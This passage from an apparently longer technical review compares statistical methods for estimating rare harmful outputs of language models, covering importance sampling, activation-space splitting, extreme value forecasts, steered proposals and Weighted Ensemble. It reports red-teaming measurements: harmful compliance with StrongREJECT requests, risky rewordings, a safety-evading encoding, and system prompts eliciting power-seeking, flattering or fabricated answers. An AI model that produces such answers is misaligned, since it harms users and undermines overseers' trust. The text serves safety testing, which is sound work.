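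The loss is infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed each method's output x into a·xᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other target tokens. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (stands for plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
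| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-by-token sampler | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Markov chain sampler | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers beat QLD on average, and QLD beat the two baselines. The Markov chain sampler did relatively better on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

They also measured the squared error of the estimated log probability. By this measure, the Markov chain sampler was typically off by a factor of about five on the four-layer model, compared with 14 for the best constant estimate. That is useful, but far from the 10% accuracy that importance sampling can reach when the tester knows the failure set.

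The averages also combine very different scores from individual prompts. On the four-layer model, the Markov chain sampler scored 0.55 on a prompt that lists words with their initial letters. On hexadecimal strings it scored 2.08, not much better than the constant's 2.48.

Fitting the transformation requires the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. The transformation also hides failed searches, because it replaces every estimate of zero with a constant, b, that was fitted to those true probabilities.

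### Lowering the estimate by training

If an estimate of the failure probability is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, developers could train the model to reduce the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the failure and training the model on them, which is essentially adversarial training. Wu and Hilton argue that reducing a probability estimate is therefore more general than adversarial training. An activation-based estimate doesn't depend on any failing input, so reducing it could work where adversarial training has no failing inputs to train on.

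They support this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives a particular code is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. But the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

The argument shows that such methods could be useful, but not that QLD is good enough. A model trained to lower its QLD estimate might do so by making a and b more dependent, which would make the estimate wrong without making failures rarer. Wu and Hilton didn't run this kind of training.

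Wu and Hilton name two main limits of their experiments. First, real prompts don't consist of independent tokens, although a second language model could supply a more realistic distribution. Second, developers could filter out a dangerous single token, whereas the behaviour that worries people usually takes a long response or a series of actions. They point out that a tester can still reduce a complicated behaviour to one token, for example by asking another model whether some code contains bugs and checking whether it outputs "yes".

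### Splitting in activation space

Splitting depends on making small changes to inputs. In a driving simulation, the tester can change a vehicle's speed by a tiny amount. The tester can't change text by such a small amount, because replacing even one token can completely change the model's output.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, get round this by applying splitting to the activations. Their method starts with 2,000 activations from real inputs. The risk score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, and failure means a score of zero or more. The stages are those of ordinary splitting, and at each one the Markov chain moves every copy for 900 steps:

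u′ = u + h · ∇ log π(u) + √(2h) · noise

Here u is the rescaled activation, h is the step size and π is a distribution fitted to real activations. The gradient term pulls each copy towards typical activations. During these moves, the method needs to run only the final step of the model, which turns an activation into logits.

Parulekar and Liu also replace the loss. With true probability p and estimate p̂, theirs is

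p^(α−2) · ∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, so the test no longer needs Wu and Hilton's transformation. The tester chooses α according to which errors matter more. With ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 treats a factor of ten in either direction equally. These are the average losses for α = 1.5:

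| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token sampler | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Markov chain sampler | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Splitting in activation space | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Without the transformation, QLD moves ahead of both importance samplers, which often return zero for the rarest tokens. Part of QLD's improvement may come from Parulekar and Liu finding and fixing a bug in its code. The importance samplers' losses depend heavily on ε. At the value used here, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 for one with probability 10⁻⁵.

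Splitting has the lowest loss on every model, although the two-layer result is close to a tie. But a loss of 17 is equivalent to every estimate being off by a factor of about 110. The average weights the worst errors heavily, so most estimates are probably more accurate than that.

With α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more, QLD has a lower loss than splitting on every model. On the one-layer model, the loss is 8 for QLD and 670 for splitting. QLD avoids the largest penalties because it tends to overestimate. Splitting's estimates are more often close to the truth but sometimes far too low, so a tester who mainly fears missing a danger might prefer QLD.

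Estimates for the rarest tokens are hard to judge because those tokens appeared so few times in the brute-force run. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion inputs contain about four failures, so the "true" value has a relative error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated the comparison by number of failures. Splitting had the lower symmetric loss in every group with fewer than 2,000 failures. QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models in the group with more failures, which corresponds to probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

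The methods also used different amounts of computing time. On the two-layer model, splitting took about 400 seconds per target token, compared with just over a second for QLD and one or two minutes for the importance samplers. By the paper's count of arithmetic operations, using splitting to estimate probabilities for 256 tokens takes about as much computation as running the model on two billion inputs. That is almost half the computation of the brute-force run, which produced estimates for every token at once. Splitting could be more worthwhile on a large model, where a full run takes far more computation than the final step, but Parulekar and Liu tested only small models.

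### Activations are not prompts

The method estimates how often an activation drawn from the fitted distribution π produces the target token. This equals the probability over real prompts only if activations that produce the token are as likely under π as they are over real prompts. The tester can't check this directly, because almost none of the recorded activations produce the token.

Some activations may also not correspond to any prompt. There are infinitely many possible activations but only finitely many prompts of a given length, so π can assign a positive probability to a failure that no prompt can cause. If π instead gives too little probability to activations that real prompts produce, the estimate is too low.

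Parulekar and Liu found clear evidence of the second problem. They model each of the 512 rescaled coordinates separately with a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. Its "degrees of freedom" setting controls how heavy they are. On hexadecimal strings, they counted how many of 12 target tokens had an estimate at least 1,000 times too low:

| Fitted distribution | Share at least 1,000 times too low |
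|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (used in the main tests) | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Gaussian | 92% |

At 5 degrees of freedom, a single token accounts for 8%. The estimate was no longer 1,000 times too low with a distribution that allows extreme values in many coordinates at once. The other two input distributions tested were much less sensitive. But with a Gaussian, nearly every hexadecimal estimate would have been badly wrong.

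Repeating the method wouldn't have exposed the error, because the five runs for each token agreed closely even when their estimates were far from the truth. Differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the total variation in the error. The Markov chain checks also looked normal. A badly placed proposal causes the same kind of hidden underestimate, but here the cause is the model of the activations. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence that testers should combine with tests on real inputs, not as safety guarantees.

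### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) draw a moderate number of prompts from the distribution expected in use and measure each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that one random response to it shows the bad behaviour. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of prompts. This method needs neither a proposal distribution nor a failure in the test.

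The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes as the number of draws grows. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and assume that the largest scores follow the Gumbel shape. For high scores this implies a straight line:

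ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. They expect the Gumbel shape by analogy with training, where a model's loss falls predictably as computation increases. Trying more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, since it raises the highest probability found. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The method predicts that it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. It forecasts about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 0.003 for the riskiest in a million.

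Ten points don't determine the slope precisely. Even the most efficient fit to ten points from a perfect Gumbel tail estimates the slope with a relative standard error of about 32%. An error of that size moves the one-in-a-million forecast to about 0.0005 or 0.012, depending on its direction. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set, and list uncertainty estimates as future work.

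### How good the forecasts were

In their main test, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They measured the probability that Anthropic's Claude models would give one specific harmful answer. A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate even a tiny probability of this kind exactly in one run. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual highest values.

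The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average and were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. A baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores missed by 2.4 on average. If both figures for the forecasts cover the same set, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* quotes a figure of 86% within one order of magnitude, which covers forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

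The advantage was larger for forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability when the test contained hardly any such prompts. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 0.76 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.04 for the baseline. A bell curve fitted to all the prompts can describe typical prompts well but still be badly wrong about the rare ones.

Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that developers give a model for a particular job, and asked how likely each was to make the model choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Many of those cases were easy because the test already contained a system prompt that usually led to the bad answer. In the other cases, where a developer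 would need a forecast, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline, so the relative advantage was much smaller.

All of these tests extrapolate by less than a factor of 1,000 and keep the same distribution of prompts. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion would be a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they couldn't check this at that scale. They also warn that real attackers change their prompts in response to the model.

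### Tail assumptions and coverage assumptions

Extrapolation assumes that the riskiest prompts in the test belong to the same smooth tail as the far riskier prompts outside it. Importance sampling makes no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it requires a proposal distribution that covers the important failures.

Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses an unusual encoding that gets past the model's safety training 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including no such prompt. In that case, the straight line in the earlier example would predict a failure probability below 0.001 for the riskiest prompt in 100,000, when the true figure is 0.9. An importance sampler that never samples the encoding would also miss this risk. But if the tester learns of the encoding from a red team or an incident report, adding it to the proposal corrects the estimate. Extrapolation can't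 use that information as simply, because it requires every prompt to be an ordinary draw from the real distribution.

A badly fitted tail, unlike missed failures, can make the estimate too high or too low. In Jones and colleagues' main test, most of the errors were overestimates, which are safer than underestimates. But the test covered only 19 topics and a few models, and the method doesn't guarantee that errors will usually be overestimates.

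The forecasts also need accurate elicitation probabilities for individual prompts. When the bad behaviour can take many forms, the tester can't calculate these probabilities from one specific answer and has to sample responses. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses per prompt, or 500 if too few prompts showed the behaviour. With 100 responses, the smallest estimate above zero is 1%, so a prompt that fails once in a million responses looks the same as one that never fails. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to measure these probabilities more efficiently.

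## Language models: rare responses to a single prompt

A language model usually picks each token at random, so it can refuse a request a thousand times and comply the next time. A tester who collects one answer per prompt will rarely see the compliant response. In this section the prompt stays fixed, the random quantity X is the response, and p is the probability that it is harmful.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the exact probability of that response. The importance sampling weights therefore contain no modelling error. Testers of self-driving cars lack this advantage because they have to model how real traffic behaves. Testers of language models still have to decide which prompts to test.

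### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five models trained to refuse them. The requests used no tricks to get past the safety training. Each model gave one answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and then 10,000 random answers. A separate judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. These are the shares of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

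| Model | Greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column shows that a single greedy answer is weak evidence of how a model behaves when many people ask the same thing. The column isn't a failure rate, because its values would keep rising with more samples. A request with p = 10⁻⁴ already has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 10,000.

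It is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those mistakes alone would make 63% of requests appear to have a harmful answer. The Olmo result, with 17.9% of requests flagged, suggests that the real error rate is lower. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, a rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have flagged more requests than that. The judge may err more often on the other models' answers, but false alarms probably don't explain most of the 74%.

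### A steered copy of the model as the proposal

Angell and colleagues use a steered copy of the original model as their unsafe proposal model. They shift the copy's internal activations by an adjustable amount while it writes, which makes it more likely to comply. If the shift is too strong, harmful answers become common but stop resembling the ones the original would give. This is the same mistake as centring the bell curve at 11 when failures start at 5.

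Two adjustments keep the proposal closer to the original model. One is the token-by-token mixing described earlier. The other is to sample from the proposal for a set number of tokens and then from the original model for the rest of the response, so the weight stops changing after the switch.

Three settings remain: the strength of the shift, the mixing share and the handover point. Angell and colleagues choose them from a grid with the cross-entropy method, starting from responses generated under randomly chosen settings. They use 10% of the requests to make this choice, then use the chosen proposal for all the requests.

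A single proposal is convenient but may suit some requests much better than others. The paper's formula weights each request in proportion to its failure probability. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores, a request with p = 0.1 influences the settings 1,000 times as much as one with p = 10⁻⁴. The settings would then suit the requests where plain sampling already works.

### How large the weights can get

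Because token weights multiply, mixing in a share a of the original at every token doesn't cap a response's weight at 1/a. After t tokens the cap is

a^(−t)

With a = 0.5, the cap is 1,024 if the handover comes after 10 tokens and about a million if it comes after 20. A larger share of the original lowers the cap a lot. With a = 0.9, the cap is 2.9 after 10 tokens and 194 after 50.

Suppose a model answers a request harmfully once in 1,000 responses, and half of those harmful responses begin with ten tokens that look like a refusal. If the steered copy practically never begins that way, the mixture with a = 0.5 can produce these harmful responses as rarely as once in two million draws. A run of 1,000 draws will miss them, and the estimate will be half the true value. Choosing between the two models once per response, which caps the weight at 2, would help, but 1,000 draws would still include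 one of these responses only 22% of the time.

The cap also doesn't give a useful upper limit on p. With a cap of 1,024 and no harmful response in 1,000 draws, the rule for defensive mixtures gives a 95% upper limit of about 3, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include every token of the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the final answer. For a conversation, the weights multiply over all the model's turns, and the tester also needs a model of what the user would say.

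### How well the estimates hold up

With 1,000 draws per request, the importance sampling estimates generally agreed with plain estimates from 10,000 draws. Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and give the example of estimating probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 draws. At that probability, 500 plain draws would include no failures 95% of the time.

They also estimated how often two models flatter the user or make things up, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer trait.

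These results are encouraging, but the reference is imprecise for very rare failures, where the method would be most useful. At p = 10⁻⁴, 10,000 plain draws produce one failure on average, so agreement with the reference can't confirm much more than the order of magnitude.

The comparison also leaves out every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 plain draws. According to the table above, that is about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo. This exclusion biases the reference values upward for the requests that remain. A request with p = 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference value is at least ten times too high.

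The reported advantage of importance sampling also depends partly on how Angell and colleagues score estimates of zero, and their choice may exaggerate it. They measure errors on a logarithmic scale and replace any estimate below 10⁻⁶, including zero, with 10⁻⁶. At p = 10⁻⁴, plain sampling with 1,000 draws returns zero 90% of the time, and each zero then counts as 100 times too low. If they had replaced zero with half a failure in 1,000 draws, each zero would have counted as five times too high.

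Some of the estimates are far too small to check. For one request, the method put the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 at 5.0 × 10⁻¹². Ten thousand plain draws without a failure would give an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 60 million times higher. The estimate means the harmful answers that the proposal found are extremely unlikely under the original model, but the proposal may have missed more likely ones.

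This affects how to read their most striking result. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make failures more likely. For the same Phi-4 request, the estimate rose from 5.0 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ under the most harmful rewording. Plain sampling could confirm the higher figure. The two estimates imply a 300-million-fold rise, but if 10,000 plain draws of the original wording contained no failure, they would confirm only that the probability rose at least fivefold.

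The general finding about wording has better support, because Angell and colleagues checked it with plain sampling. For 100 of the requests, they sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The estimates are therefore good enough to find risky wordings, however accurate they are for very small probabilities.

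They then used the estimates to predict risk on new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the other 70% well. But a random split usually puts rewordings of the same request in both groups, so most of the other 70% were new versions of requests already tested. Unlike the extreme value forecasts of Jones and colleagues, this formula also gives zero chance that a new prompt will exceed the highest failure probability in the test.

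### Rewriting the ending of a response

A tester can also sample rare responses without building a second model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, do this with a Markov chain. They give each response x a score φ(x) and sample from a distribution proportional to

f(x) · exp( b·φ(x) )

where b controls how strongly the sampler favours high scores. At each step, the chain cuts the current response at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. If the score goes up, the chain keeps the new version. If it goes down, the chain keeps it with probability exp(b × the change in score). In an example from a talk by Dorman and colleagues, the score drops from 2.26 to 0.91, and with b = 0.1 the chain accepts the change with probability 0.87.

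The original model writes every new ending, so its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule and the tester needs only the text and its score. As with Wu and Hilton's Markov chain sampler, the tester also has to estimate each distribution's normalising constant. Dorman and colleagues run chains at several values of b, add some plain samples, and solve for all the constants together. This works only if distributions with neighbouring values of b overlap.

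The language model tests used TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes children's stories, mostly with one prompt about a rhinoceros. The two scores were the log-probability of the response and a readability index, which estimates the reading age a text requires. Hard-to-read text is a reasonable stand-in for bad behaviour in a model trained to write for small children.

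The chains and a plain run of 4.2 million responses each used about 400 million generated tokens per score. In the tails, the chains gave much narrower confidence intervals and produced estimates where the plain run had no samples. In the talk, Dorman and colleagues report probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from around a million samples and call this a 10⁸-fold improvement. That figure is the number of samples plain sampling would need to see one such response, divided by the number they used. It doesn't measure accuracy, and a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ is too small to check with a plain run.

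Dorman and colleagues are more cautious in their error analysis. When they doubled the length of the chains, some tail estimates changed by nearly their full size, and they conclude that these are probably right to within an order of magnitude. They discarded samples wherever parallel chains disagreed, which happened at the strongest values of b. At those values, some chains got stuck on a single extreme response because almost every change lowered the score. But as with repeated splitting runs, agreement between chains can't rule out a missed fault. The confidence intervals can't either, because they come from resampling the chains.

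Many of the least readable rare responses repeated one syllable dozens of times. The model gave such text a fairly high probability, even though the training data contained nothing like it. Dorman and colleagues suggest that a simple limit on repeated tokens would filter out many of these responses.

The main obstacle in safety testing is the score. If the tester only labels responses safe or unsafe, all safe responses have the same score, so the chain accepts every move between them and finds an unsafe response only by chance, much as plain sampling would. Dorman and colleagues recommend a graded substitute, such as a count of suspicious words, but the quality of the estimate then depends on how well that substitute guides the chain towards real failures. They leave testing with a safety measure on a larger model to future work.

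### Copying promising partial answers

Weighted Ensemble, the method of Liu and colleagues, is a form of splitting. It also uses only text written by the original model, but it decides during writing which partial responses deserve more samples:

1. Start N responses, each with weight 1/N, and let the model extend all of them by a few tokens.
2. Sort the partial responses into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending in failure.
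3. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill a group's places by drawing from its members at random, in proportion to their weights, and share the group's total weight equally among the copies.
4. Repeat until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial responses look promising and 990 don't. After step 3 there are 500 copies in each group. Each promising copy has weight 0.01/500 = 0.00002, and each of the others has weight 0.99/500 = 0.00198. Compared with plain sampling, the tester now samples 50 times as many continuations of the promising partial responses, and each failure among them counts 1/50 as much.

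The grouping determines how much noise the copying adds. If a group has total weight W and n places, each copy adds W/n times its own chance of eventual failure. With independent draws, the variance from that group is

n · (W/n)² · V = W²V/n

where V is the variance of the failure chances within the group. If all members of a group have the same chance of failing, V is zero and copying adds no noise.

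Nobody knows these chances while the model is still writing, so Liu and colleagues need a substitute. They can score the partial text with the classifier that will judge the final response, but a short opening often contains no sign of what follows. Their hybrid version groups early partial responses by the model's internal activations and switches to the classifier's score later.

### Unbiased, but often too low

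Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any number of responses and any way of grouping them. At the start, the sum of each partial response's weight times its chance of eventual failure is exactly p. Letting the model write more tokens doesn't change this sum on average, and neither does copying within a group, because each member gets copies in proportion to its weight. Once the responses are complete, every chance is 0 or 1, and the sum is the estimate.

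The proof concerns the average over many runs. In the example above, suppose that only one response in the unpromising group is heading for failure. In 60% of runs, cutting that group from 990 members to 500 removes that response, so the run misses the failure. In the other runs, each surviving copy counts almost twice as much as before, which keeps the average correct.

The experiments show how large this effect can be. In one test, a story-writing model called TinyStories-33M continued a prompt about a girl who finds a cabinet, and a classifier scored each story for toxicity. About a million plain samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each method then had 14,336 samples per run, and Liu and colleagues report results over 40 runs. They also ran the method of Angell and colleagues and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to guide the model towards failure as it writes.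 Probabilities in the table are per 100,000:

| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that gave zero | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Method of Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.6 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.4 |
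| Weighted Ensemble, best hybrid | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.2 |

(The gain is the number of samples plain sampling needs divided by the number the method needs. Liu and colleagues give it only for Weighted Ensemble, and the first two figures apply the same formula to their results.)

Only the hybrid version beat plain sampling, and only by a factor of about two. Even for the hybrid, the standard deviation of one run is about 1.6 times the true probability. Estimates can't be negative, so a spread that large means that many low runs offset a few very high ones. If the estimates followed a log-normal distribution, the median run would give about half the true probability, and about 7% of runs would give less than a tenth of it. Still, the method returns a nonzero estimate, while plain sampling with the same budget would return zero 84% of the time.

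Liu and colleagues compare methods mainly by how far the average over all runs is from the reference. The hybrid versions were off by 1% to 4%, twisted sequential Monte Carlo by 10.5%, and the method of Angell and colleagues by 35%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25% even for the best hybrid, and the reference has a standard error of 28% because it is based on about 13 toxic stories.

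They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT requests, using five runs of 1,024 samples each. These failures weren't very rare, with reference probabilities of 2.6% for a disinformation request and 3.8% for a hate speech request. The hybrid version's average estimates for the two requests were 14% and 16% too low, respectively. Those from the method of Angell and colleagues were 31% and 44% too low, and those from twisted sequential Monte Carlo were 54% and 79% too low.

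Shortfalls as large as the last two are hard to explain by chance and look like the effect of a proposal that misses some failures. But they may be due more to this particular setup than to the method of Angell and colleagues in general. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the proposal produced harmful answers 2.3% and 1.9% of the time, less often than the original model did, so its settings were probably poor for these requests.

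Plain sampling would also have done about as well as the hybrid version on both requests, with a relative error of 16% to 19% from 1,024 samples. The hybrid version seemed to help more with a request about illegal goods, where failure was rarer, with a reference probability of 0.25%. Its estimates varied less than half as much as estimates from plain sampling would, although five runs are too few to measure this well.

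### When the definition of failure changes

Developers may decide after a test that a wider range of responses should count as harmful. Plain samples are still usable, because the tester can judge them again. Weighted Ensemble samples are too, because the original model generated every token and the unbiasedness proof also applies to the new definition.

If the definition of failure changes, samples from a proposal designed for the old definition may not be reusable. The ideal proposal for the old definition produces only responses that fail under that definition, so it gives zero probability to responses that fail only under the new one. A real proposal will usually give those responses some probability, but it may be so small that a run never includes one.

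Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold in stages, from 5 to 3, without drawing new samples. Probabilities are again per 100,000:

| Toxicity threshold | Plain reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Method of Angell and colleagues | Weighted Ensemble hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
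| 3 | 28.9 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

All three methods were close at the original threshold. At the lowest threshold, the two proposals missed about 60% of the failure probability, while Weighted Ensemble was within 2%. A proposal that works well for one set of failures can thus give a low estimate for a larger set. The tester can correct this by fitting a new proposal and sampling again, which takes more computation.

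The change was fairly mild, because the new failures were less toxic versions of the old ones. If the new definition had added an unrelated kind of harm, Weighted Ensemble would have drawn few samples from openings that lead to it. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the estimate from a single run could easily be too low.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri avoid weights altogether in their forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one sampled response). They use two models, Qwen 3 4B and a version of it that no longer refuses harmful requests. Before each token, they combine the scores the two models give to every possible next token:

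α · original + (1 − α) · less safe version

The combined model is the original model at α = 1 and the less safe one at α = 0. The method measures how often the combined model complies with a request at values of α where compliance is fairly common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, and extends the line to α = 1. If the model complies 30% of the time at α = 0.6 and 3% at α = 0.7, the line predicts a compliance rate of 3 in 100,000 for the original model.

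One partial reason to expect a straight line is that the logarithm of a fixed response's probability is linear in α, apart from a correction that makes the token probabilities sum to one. But many different responses count as compliance, and adding up their probabilities bends the curve upwards, which would make the prediction too low. The correction bends the curve downwards. Pernice and Aranguri present the straight line as an empirical finding that may not hold in other settings, not as a theoretical result. They also say that the method needs a second model in which the behaviour is more common.

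Extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts than plain sampling to rank harmful prompts by risk equally well. The researchers started with 200 harmful prompts, kept those that got no compliant answer in 100 tries, and split them into two groups by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 tries. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random prompt from the riskier group above a random prompt from the other. A method whose estimates were all 1,000 times too low would get the same score, so the test shows that extrapolation can sort prompts by risk, but not that its probabilities are accurate.

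It also beat a simple form of importance sampling that drew every response from the less safe model, without the mixing, handover or tuned settings that Angell and colleagues use.

The fit is also likely biased. Pernice and Aranguri move α towards 1 and stop at the first value with no compliant answers. With 100 rollouts, the smallest measurable rate above zero is 1%, so a true rate of 0.3% enters the fit only when the measured rate is more than three times the true rate. This flattens the line and raises the prediction.

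The line would instead underestimate the failure rate if some failures didn't depend on refusals. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses because it misunderstands the request, and removing its refusals doesn't change that rate. Based on the compliance that refusals do control, the line might predict a rate of one in ten million. The tester would need thousands of rollouts close to α = 1 to notice the error.

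### What the tester needs access to

"Black box" can mean several things for a language model, and most of these methods need more than finished responses:

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Finished responses |
| Markov chain sampling | Continuations of partial responses, and a graded score |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | Continuations of partial responses, and a score for them |
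| Weighted Ensemble, hybrid | The same, plus the model's internal activations |
| Steered proposal | Model internals for steering, and token probabilities for the weights |
| Interpolation | Scores for every possible next token, and a less safe version of the model |

Developers have all of this for their own models, but outside testers often don't. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals could work without internals if the tester can write the start of a response and see the token probabilities. Dorman and colleagues point out that their chains could be used on closed models because they don't need the model's weights. The score-only version of Weighted Ensemble also works without internals, although it needed more samples than plain sampling in the story test. A tester who can only send prompts to a hosted model and read the complete replies can't use any of these methods except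 plain sampling.
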